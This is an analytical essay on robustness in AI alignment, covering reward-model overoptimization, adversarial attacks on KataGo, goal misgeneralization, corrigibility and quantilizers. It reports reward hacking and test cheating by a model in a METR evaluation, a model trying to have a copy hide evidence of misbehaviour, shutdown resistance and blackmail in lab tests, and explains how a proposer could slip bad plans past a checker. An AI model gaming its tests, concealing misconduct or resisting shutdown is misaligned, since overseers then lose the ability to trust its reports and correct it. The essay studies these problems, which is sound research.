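Demski remarks that robustness is necessary for robust optimization, in the alignment sense. This is nearly trivial if it concerns only the errors that a system's values actually contain, since an optimizer that does well despite those errors tolerates them more or less by definition. The remark is much more controversial if it means that the system must also tolerate the worst errors in a far larger class, most of which will never occur.

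In the earlier example of a thousand plans, the proxy's only error is to rank a disaster first. A cautious system that considers only 100 familiar plans, none of them the disaster, does well with this proxy, so it tolerates the one error that exists. But an adversary who could choose where to put the overrated disaster would put it among those 100 plans, and the system would then choose it. People disagree about whether this matters, since nothing in the example changes which plan the proxy overrates.

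### Searching for value also finds errors

The main argument for the stronger claim is that searching hard for options with high proxy utility also selects for the proxy's errors, even without a hostile agent. An option can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and the search favours both kinds.

The effect is easiest to see when every option is truly worth 0. Suppose the system estimates each option's worth with a random error that follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the estimate for a randomly chosen option is right, but the estimate for the option that looks best is too high, by an amount that grows with the number of options.

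| Number of options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Selection also makes rare errors common. Only about one option in 740 has an error above 3, but the option that looks best out of 1,000 has an error that large 74% of the time. A designer who tested the estimates on a random sample of options would conclude that such errors are rare.

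Overestimation doesn't do any harm by itself. Every option in the example is worth 0, so the system loses nothing by choosing the wrong one. If the options differ in true worth, a harder search may find better options as well as larger errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true worth and error are independent and both follow bell curves centred on 0:

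expected true worth = proxy score × variance of true worth / (variance of true worth + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, half of a high score reflects true worth, on average. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of about 4.58 and an average true worth of about 2.29. The chosen option is typically worth less than its score, but choosing it still does much better on average than choosing at random, and having more options would improve the result further.

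The argument is therefore missing a premise. Search makes things worse only if it gets far enough to find errors that are very large or tend to fall on bad options, like the heavy-tailed and correlated errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

### Does a planner attack its own values?

In an online debate on whether safety properties must withstand an adversary, the writer who opened it doubted that there would be one. If a system is trying to break its own safeguards, the writer argued, its designers have already made a serious mistake and should correct that instead of strengthening the safeguards. The writer accepted that a public chatbot has to withstand users who try to make it misbehave. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a short list of reasons for concern, is mostly about such outside attackers. But the need to withstand them doesn't show that safeguards must also withstand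 the optimizer they are meant to constrain.

Several people replied that the attack comes from the planner, the part of the system that makes plans. The planner looks for plans that the system's value function rates highly, including plans that the function overrates. One person compared this to a role-playing game in which the players discover that the rules let them turn bread, garlic and a cheap potion into an enormous explosion. They use it to kill every enemy, which ruins the long battles the organizer had prepared. The players don't wish the organizer any harm and are only playing well by rules that contain a mistake.

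A critic answered that sensible agents don't plan by searching for whatever gets the highest rating. The two sides argued over an imaginary system that has learned to value diamonds, but whose value function would also rate a cheap imitation highly. The critic thought the system would keep seeking diamonds, because its training had rewarded thoughts about mines and jewellers. Making the imitation takes different steps, and the system would have no reason to think of them unless it was trying to maximize its own rating. Similarly, someone who wants a million dollars doesn't usually look for the easiest way to become convinced that she has it.

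The reply was that an intelligent system would think of the imitation while looking for diamonds and would see nothing wrong with it, because the imitation counts as a diamond by the system's own values. The system would object to deceiving itself, because it could foresee that it would have no diamonds. The designers could forbid certain lines of thought, but a restriction that covers every imitation seems no easier to write than a correct value function.

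By the end, both agreed that weighing every possible future by its utility would require a utility function with no exploitable errors, although the critic thought no practical system could plan that way. They also agreed that a milder search can work despite such errors. If a program draws 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces and keeps those that an unreliable face detector scores highest, the images it keeps will probably still be faces. The detector would give even higher scores to certain meaningless patterns, but the generator almost never produces them.

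This suggests that the answer depends on how strong the search is relative to how rare the errors are. If one image in a million fools the detector, 10,000 draws have only about a 1% chance of including such an image, but ten million draws will almost certainly include one. Similarly, a system that samples familiar plans and picks a good one can work with a value function that has many errors elsewhere, but that value function may be unsafe in a system that searches a thousand times harder.

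### Helper models

A system's values don't have to be part of the system. The research nonprofit FAR.AI pointed out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most proposals for aligning an AI system rely on other AI systems to train or check it. These *helpers* include the reward model in RLHF. If the main system learns to exploit errors in a helper, the proposal fails. FAR.AI expected helpers to have exploitable errors because practically every machine learning system does.

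The danger depends on how the developers use the helper. A main system has a strong incentive to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal, because training rewards it for doing so. It has less incentive if the helper only inspects the finished system, and fewer chances to learn by trial and error what the inspection misses. FAR.AI's judgments, which it called subjective, were roughly as follows.

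| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Training with AI assistance for human judges, such as debates between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Extending an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
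| Auditing the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The low-risk methods also have drawbacks. Plain imitation can't take a system much beyond human performance, and an audit can reveal a problem but doesn't solve it. If developers repeatedly use an audit to decide which training runs to continue, they also put some optimization pressure on it, just as researchers can overfit to a test they use too often.

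Adding a second helper to check the first may not give much protection. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* notes that few text collections are as large as the internet, so different language models probably share many weaknesses. Two helpers with the same weakness would fail together, like the two computers on Ariane 5.

FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so a system that others could always trick into giving up an extra 10% in a trade would pass. This standard is much weaker than requiring good performance under every possible error.

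### Being right about the current policy

In a forum discussion of RLHF, one critic of the stronger claim argued that a reward model need not be accurate about every answer a language model could give, only roughly right, on average, about the answers it gives at present. As training changes those answers, people judge a sample of the new ones, and the developers update the reward model before the language model changes much further. A penalty on distance from the base model also slows this change. At any moment, a determined search could find terrible answers that the reward model scores highly, but nobody carries out that search.

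On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive but not more dangerous, because people have to make more corrections, and companies have a strong incentive to reduce that expense. The critic also thought the failures would mostly be harmless, since a language model that had exploited its reward model would just be less useful, and the problem would show up early, in weak systems.

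A mathematical result gives one reason to want some restriction of this kind. A proxy is *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a proof that, if policies may choose actions at random, two reward functions can have this relationship over all policies only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. The second case doesn't help with an imperfect proxy.

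A small example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose three actions have true utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and proxy utilities of 0, 6 and 10. The proxy ranks the actions correctly. But a policy that takes the third action 55% of the time and the first action 45% scores 5.5 on both measures, while a policy that always takes the second action has a proxy utility of 6 and a true utility of only 5. Switching to the second policy therefore raises the proxy utility but lowers the true utility. If a robust optimizer needed a proxy that was safe to optimize over all policies, it could not use any proxy that was even slightly wrong.

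The main reply to the critic is that a reward model may need too many corrections. Suppose it overrates answers with any of 20 flaws. Twenty corrections are enough if it learns to recognize each flaw after one correction, but it needs more than a million if people have to correct it separately for every combination of flaws. Adversarial training, which supplies such corrections systematically, has made models harder to fool but left them vulnerable, and it isn't obvious why the incidental corrections in RLHF would work better.

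Fresh human judgments may also be hardest to get where they matter most. A model that learned a task in earlier training may need only a little feedback to do it on request. Teaching it to outperform every person at a task would take far more training, and developers might then rely on the reward model for long stretches without checking it.

People also disagree about whether a mistake in training can be undone. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might remove the behaviour, or they might teach the system to hide it. One proposal was to train the system briefly, collect people's judgments of what it does, and update the reward model. The developers would then return the system to its earlier state and repeat the training with the better reward model, continuing only when people approved of the result. The system they kept would not have been trained on the discarded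 mistakes. This would take longer than ordinary RLHF, and the extra time would roughly measure how much the reward model's fragility slows training.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows the damage from over-optimization, but that each further round helps less. This partly supports both sides, since updating works but not well enough for developers to rely on it indefinitely.

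Much of the disagreement is about which part has to be robust. A quantilizer tolerates errors in its proxy because of how it chooses actions, not because the proxy is robust. In the critic's version of RLHF, the reward model is always fragile, but the training process as a whole tolerates its errors. FAR.AI was more hopeful about alignment methods that keep working when their components are vulnerable than about making every component robust. The argument from search is persuasive if we apply it to the whole system, which must tolerate the errors its own search can reach. There may be far more of these errors than people meet in ordinary use, but they needn't include every error an unlimited adversary could exploit.

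### What happens when a reward model stays fixed

Gao and colleagues measured how far a search can go before the errors outweigh its benefits. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges. They treated its scores, called "gold" scores, as true utility. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed during optimization.

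The gold score first rose and then fell. They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning and by drawing *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For the second method, the results closely followed the formula

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks when *d* is α/(2β). If the formula continues to hold, the score is back where it started at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and any further optimization leaves the model worse than if nobody had trained it. Gao and colleagues found the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then checked it with values up to 60,000, so it passed a genuine test. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*.

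The bell-curve errors described earlier can't produce this fall, so the real errors must have been of a more harmful kind, as Gao and colleagues point out.

Larger proxies and more data both delayed the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

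Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

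They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the fraction of possible answers that suit a typical prompt, then

average gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)).

Once *K* exceeds the natural logarithm log(1 + 2*pM*), allowing the system to move further from its starting point can't raise the limit on the gain, and only more data can. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the logarithm. If the logarithm was 10 before, the limit rises by about 11%.

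In the experiments, the highest gold score that each proxy could deliver grew roughly in proportion to √(log *M*), as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, log *M* explained 99.0%, and √*M* explained 80.3%. That experiment therefore hardly distinguishes √(log *M*) from log *M*, but √(log *M*) fit better for the larger proxies.

The proof also shows what a proxy would need to be safe under any amount of optimization. To show that a system can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given all the comparisons. On average, optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the true reward, though the gains stop. This is the Bayesians' ideal, and the falling gold scores in Gao's experiments show that trained reward models don't reach it.

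Both experiments support the claim that search finds harmful errors. They also show that moderate optimization of an imperfect proxy brings real improvement, and that the point where improvement stops is fairly predictable. But a developer without a gold model can't observe that point directly and has to keep asking people. Neither experiment tests the critic's main suggestion, which is to keep updating the proxy during optimization, because both kept it fixed. The "true" reward was also another model's score rather than a human judgment.

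It is not clear that better methods or larger models would solve the problem, as critics have hoped. One suggestion was to train language models directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but Aouad and colleagues cite work by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall there. The evidence on size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a case where a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion, but also a study in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable ones.

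### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a good place to look for a system that is so good on average that it has no serious weaknesses, because Go programs are built to beat opponents who are trying to beat them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time, learned by playing against itself, so it had already faced a skilled opponent in every training game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These adversaries could only make legal moves. During training, they could query KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read its internal numbers, and KataGo stayed fixed. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that doesn't look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

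Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this weakness and trained a second adversary, which found a completely different one. The second adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of its games when it used 10 million steps of search per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human.

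Amateur Go players easily beat the adversaries, although KataGo beats professionals. The adversaries beat KataGo by leading it into blunders that a human opponent would be unlikely to provoke by accident. Human experts have since learned to use the second strategy, and it works against other superhuman programs too.

The weakness also persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), cites a later announcement that KataGo should now be partially resistant.

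These results show that a system can perform excellently on average and still have terrible guaranteed performance, even if it was built for contests. They don't by themselves show that an optimizer needs a guarantee, since KataGo did what its designers wanted for years, and its weakness made little difference until someone used a lot of computing power to look for it.

They are more worrying if KataGo is the helper. Suppose a developer wanted to train a new program to play Go well and measured its progress by its results against KataGo. Optimizing hard for that measure can produce a program like the adversaries, which score almost perfectly against KataGo but lose to amateurs, even though beating a superhuman player seems an excellent proxy for skill. The comparison isn't exact, because the adversaries' training method was designed to exploit a fixed opponent, and a developer who also tested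 the new program against people would notice the problem at once. Testing against people is the critic's remedy again, and it would work here because anyone can see who won a game of Go.

### When the test is the proxy

Developers and outside evaluators also rely on proxies to find out what a system can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarizes a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counted the model as cheating when it raised its score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task prohibited.

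The result depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

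This is a clear case of a capable system finding errors in a measure without an outside attacker. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The cheating METR detected did not have to mislead anyone, since METR could mark it as failure. A faulty test, like the reward model in the critic's account, can still be useful if people notice when a system exploits it.

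METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, and took it as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But it said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Human corrections protect against a fragile proxy only while people can recognize what needs correcting.

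That may be harder for work without an automatic check. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. When models were asked to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer who used today's models to help judge such work would therefore be training against a proxy that is already less reliable than the people it replaces.

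## Why might robustness not be enough?

Demski said that robustness may not be sufficient for robust optimization, but he gave no proof. He would be wrong if "robustness" were meant in its strongest sense, that a system is certain to do well by its designer's true values whatever errors actually occur, because such a system would already solve his problem. Existing robustness results are much weaker. Each one fixes a performance measure and a perturbation set, and a system can meet the resulting guarantee while being useless or dangerous.

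### Doing nothing

Like the six computers with no cables, a burrito machine that never switches on is insensitive to errors but useless. So insensitivity is not enough, but the example doesn't show that high guaranteed performance is also insufficient, because the machine doesn't have it.

A machine that does nothing can still have the best possible guarantee. Suppose a robot mouse has to find cheese in mazes chosen by an adversary, and in one of the mazes a wall seals off the cheese. Every strategy scores 0 in that maze, so every strategy has a guaranteed performance of 0, and a mouse that never moves ties for first place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that training for the best worst-case performance can fail when some situations offer little reward to any strategy. Regret measures how far a strategy's score falls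 below the best possible score in the same maze. Every strategy has a regret of 0 in the sealed maze, but the idle mouse has high regret in all the others, so comparing strategies by their worst-case regret breaks the tie.

Less extreme caution also has drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers making AI systems optimize less strongly, as quantilizers do. It doesn't expect this to be worthwhile, because the restriction weakens all of a system's planning, not only the harmful part.

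### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it with coins in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It had robust capabilities without a robust objective, which Langosco and colleagues first called an "objective robustness failure" and later *goal misgeneralization*.

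The agent earned points only for getting the coin, so the reward was correct. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in training, so both earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

It was also hard to tell what the agent had learned to pursue. One part of it estimated how valuable each position was, and these estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. A designer who inspected only the estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

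An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops functioning. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could find out by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the guide around the obstacles and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan with a model of the world. If the goal is wrong, improving the model can make things worse, because the agent pursues that goal more competently.

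The CoinRun agent is fragile under Demski's definition if performance means collecting coins and the adversary may move the coin, so it isn't strictly a counterexample to that definition. It looks robust only when the test is whether it can finish the level. One remedy is therefore to have an adversary look for situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when this helps. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the top left corner of 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner has an average score within 0.01 of the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum, so it may well produce this mouse, which will do badly if the cheese is usually elsewhere after training. An adversary who picks the mazes with the highest regret would choose the ones where the cheese is not in that corner,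 and the mouse would have to learn to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the mazes that the adversary may choose.

In their experiments, ordinary training on this task kept producing corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% of the mazes did. The most advanced method, given the exact regret, did well in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 could distinguish the two goals. But when it had to estimate regret in a harder game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

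The theorem assumes that the adversary can choose the distinguishing situations and that the reward is correct in them. If the first assumption fails, the training environment may be ambiguous between two substantially different goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. If the reward is wrong in unusual situations, an adversary that seeks them out will teach the wrong goal more thoroughly.

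### Correction as a disturbance

A designer who notices that a system has the wrong goal can try to change it, but that attempt is also a perturbation. A system that keeps its goal under every perturbation will therefore keep a bad one. Corrigibility requires the system to be deliberately non-robust to its designer's corrections.

An agent's goals can persist after correction even if the agent does not resist it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them on a second object. Each of the resulting 108 agents chose between two objects in 276 pairings. The training did not determine these choices, but they were fairly consistent. About 90% of the time, simple scores for the objects predicted which of the two an agent would reach more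 often.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being crosses, that feature became more important to the agent, which learned less about the second object's new features. Swapping the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. These agents had no means of interfering with their training, so they weren't resisting it, but a developer still can't assume that later training will erase an earlier mistake.

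Active resistance is the greater worry. An agent that expects people to change its goal also expects to achieve less of its current one, so it has an incentive to resist. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this incentive doesn't require an unusual goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses a Palisade Research test in which an AI model resisted shutdown and an Anthropic test in which models resorted to blackmail. It attributes both results to training that taught the models to value their continued operation more than human correction, though other explanations are possible. It also reports that better training data cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

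Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to remove the incentive. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 100 points for a full day's work and nothing if someone switches it off, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it starts cleaning at once, it expects 50 points. If it first disables its switch, it loses 5 points' worth of cleaning time but expects 95 points, so it disables the switch. Hudson's method instead scores each action by the reward the robot would expect if interference had already been prevented without losing any points. Cleaning at once now scores 100 and disabling the switch first scores 95, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The robot must also consider only the score of its present action, or it might find reasons to tamper with the switch later.

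According to Hudson, this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance, and it produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the new goal as an instruction. It leaves people able to correct a wrong goal, but doesn't make the goal right.

### Changes that ought to matter

Sometimes a system should respond to a perturbation. If someone alters a picture of a 3 until it has become a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that don't alter the correct label and not sensitive enough to changes that do. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training a classifier to resist small changes makes it even less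 sensitive to changes that alter the correct label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used this fault against a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier had been proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test pictures even if an adversary changed every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures within that limit to look like different digits, some with a program and some by hand, and asked 40 people what they saw.

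| Altered pictures | Number | People mostly agreed on a new digit | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by a program | 100 | 37% | 63% |
| Made by hand | 50 | 88% | 12% |

The classifier gave the original answer for 96 of the 100 pictures made by the program, as expected from the proof. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the classifier's answer seldom changes. The claim of 87% accuracy also depends on the assumption that the right answer never changes.

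A smaller budget reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained against larger changes agreed with people less often on such pictures, but even those trained against changes smaller than 0.1 did worse than a classifier with no defence. Training on rotated and shifted digits also helped, but only partly.

They also proved that no simple measure of distance can solve it. An ideal measure would place every picture of a 3 closer to any other 3 than to a 5. Anyone with such a measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one, so constructing the measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. This resembles the objection that describing the right class of adversaries may be as hard as describing the right utility function.

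The result also qualifies the advice to enlarge the perturbation set when in doubt. A guarantee over a larger set is stronger only if the performance measure is still correct throughout that set.

### Robust yet fragile

Like Ariane 5, the model forest in Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* is "robust yet fragile". The forest grows on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A spark lands on one square, and if a tree is there, the fire destroys it and every tree connected to it. The planner knows where sparks are likely and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average. Good plans leave lines of empty squares as firebreaks, close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. Under the best plans, more than 90% of the squares still had trees after the fire.

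Such a forest is extremely sensitive to mistakes. One tree in the wrong square lets a fire cross a break, and if sparks fall in new places, they land in the large unprotected blocks. Carlson and Doyle think power grids, computer networks and living things have the same combination of strengths and weaknesses.

A smaller forest makes the tradeoff easy to calculate. Suppose it has 60 trees in the north and 60 in the south, 90% of sparks land in the north, and the planner has enough firebreaks to divide the forest into eight blocks. The average loss is lowest with six blocks of 10 trees in the north and two blocks of 30 in the south. The table compares this division with four blocks of 15 in each half.

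| Blocks north and south | Average loss, 90% of sparks in the north | Average loss, 90% in the south | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 12 trees | 28 trees | 30 trees |
| 4 and 4 | 15 trees | 15 trees | 15 trees |

The first plan is better by three trees if the forecast is right and worse by 13 if the sparks move south.

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* replies that the fragility comes from what the planner chose to optimize. If the planner tries to avoid large losses as well as a high average loss, disastrous fires become much rarer. The even plan is the cautious one, since it gives up three trees on average to halve the largest fire. Carlson and Doyle accept that a planner can protect a forest against design flaws or extra sparks by giving up some yield. The tradeoff also depends on resources being fixed. With 12 firebreak blocks instead of eight, the planner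 could have six blocks of 10 in each half and beat both plans in every column.

The forest is only an analogy for most real systems. Carlson and Doyle stress that it isn't a realistic model of any particular system, and *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) points out that few complex systems have a single designer who could optimize the whole. The argument is most convincing as a warning about where perturbation sets come from. A planner who takes the set from past fires and optimizes hard for it will save money by protecting less against dangers missing from the records.

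### How far to lower *q*

Demski's own doubts were about quantilizers. Lowering *q* makes a quantilizer optimize harder, but how low is safe depends on *k*, which the designer rarely knows. Demski asked what would make the designer stop lowering *q* if the results kept improving.

Testing may not reveal the danger to the designer in time. Suppose that the action with the highest proxy score is a disaster, and that a human would take it one time in a million. The designer runs the system 100 times at *q* = 0.1, then 100 times at 0.01 and 100 times at 0.001. The chance that she has seen the disaster by then is only about one in ten. If she hasn't, the proxy scores have looked better at each step. If she then lowers *q* to 0.0001, the chance of a disaster in the next 100 runs is 63%.

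In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant give a more general reason to distrust such tests. Goodhart's law takes several forms, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. Adversarial failures that come from a system's own search appear last, because a weak search never finds them. One solution would be an agent that adjusts its own threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a quantilizing agent whose threshold is set in advance, and leaves open when an agent could adjust the threshold itself.

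Demski also worried that a quantilizer might solve its problem by building a maximizer. This is a standard objection to any agent that settles for a good enough result, since maximizing is a very effective way to get one. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor replied that if humans would almost never hand the task to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

This works only while maximizers are hard to build. Demski granted that creating a superintelligent AI is currently far from the laziest way to do most jobs. In a world full of highly intelligent quantilizers, however, the tools for building a maximizer would be readily available, and a quantilizer might only need to lower its own *q* to become one. Suppose that 5% of people would give the task to a powerful optimizer they already had, and that this gets the best proxy score. A 0.1-quantilizer would then do the same half the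 time. The theorem would still be true, but it limits the quantilizer's expected hidden loss to ten times the human's, and the human's expected loss would now be very large.

### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant asks whether a design for an AI system would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the system's capabilities changed. Designers can easily leave such changes out of a perturbation set because they think of capability as part of the system rather than a perturbation to it.

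A design is robust to *scaling up* if it doesn't depend on the system being too weak to do harm. Garrabrant suggests imagining that the system succeeds in maximizing whatever it is optimizing for. Some designs use restrictions to make the easiest route to a goal harmless. These designs may fail once the system is clever enough to get around the restrictions.

Shah and colleagues observed something similar in a small simulation. An agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping more always earned it more points. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could never recover. Only the agent's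 skill changed during the simulation, while the reward stayed the same.

Robustness to *scaling down* means that a design doesn't depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that takes only actions that its predicted versions of people would approve of. This might be safe if the predictions were perfect, but if the system combines many predicted people, their errors can compound. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a system that needs 100 predictions to all be right succeeds only about 37% of the time.

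Finally, a design may depend on its parts being about equally capable. Suppose one part of a system proposes plans and another checks them, missing one bad plan in a thousand. If the proposer submits a single bad plan, the checker will almost certainly catch it. But a much stronger proposer that can predict the checker's verdicts could search 10,000 bad plans and submit one that will pass. Garrabrant calls the missing property robustness to *relative scale*. Improving only the proposer makes this system more dangerous, even though neither part has become worse at its job.

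Garrabrant didn't claim that every acceptable design must pass all these tests. Robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, and he thought people might have to rely on systems without it. In that case, he wrote, they should at least know that the systems lack it and be careful not to push them too far.

### What would have to be added

Most of these counterexamples disappear if performance means true utility and the perturbation set contains the errors that actually occur. The idle burrito machine, the agent that ignores the coin and the classifier that ignores a new digit would then all score badly. The set would have to include changes in the system's abilities and in the tools around it, as well as the errors its search can reach. The system would also have to accept correction, because designers can't be sure of getting the rest right.

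Even then, methods that each have a guarantee may fail when combined. A quantilizer magnifies the mistakes of a poor predictor, and it can do the same with a good one. A program that imitates a person might do something the person never would 1% of the time. If those mistakes get the highest proxy scores, a 0.01-quantilizer based on the program will make one every time. The imitator's guarantee and the quantilizer's both still hold, but the combination is useless. A quantilizer can even fail when combined with itself, as when its small risks multiply over a series of decisions.

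This difficulty in combining results is one reason to want the single Robust Optimization Criterion that Demski hoped for, instead of a collection of separate results. Logical induction is an encouraging precedent, but its proofs rely on a theorem prover that eventually settles many of the traders' bets. Nothing comparable settles bets about what people truly value, so a criterion for values would need another way to expose mistakes.

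Perhaps the closest later result is about minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that satisfying this criterion is necessary and sufficient for one kind of robustness, in which a policy is protected against every shift within the stated set of situations. However, they assume that the reward is reliable, while Demski's problem starts with an unreliable one.

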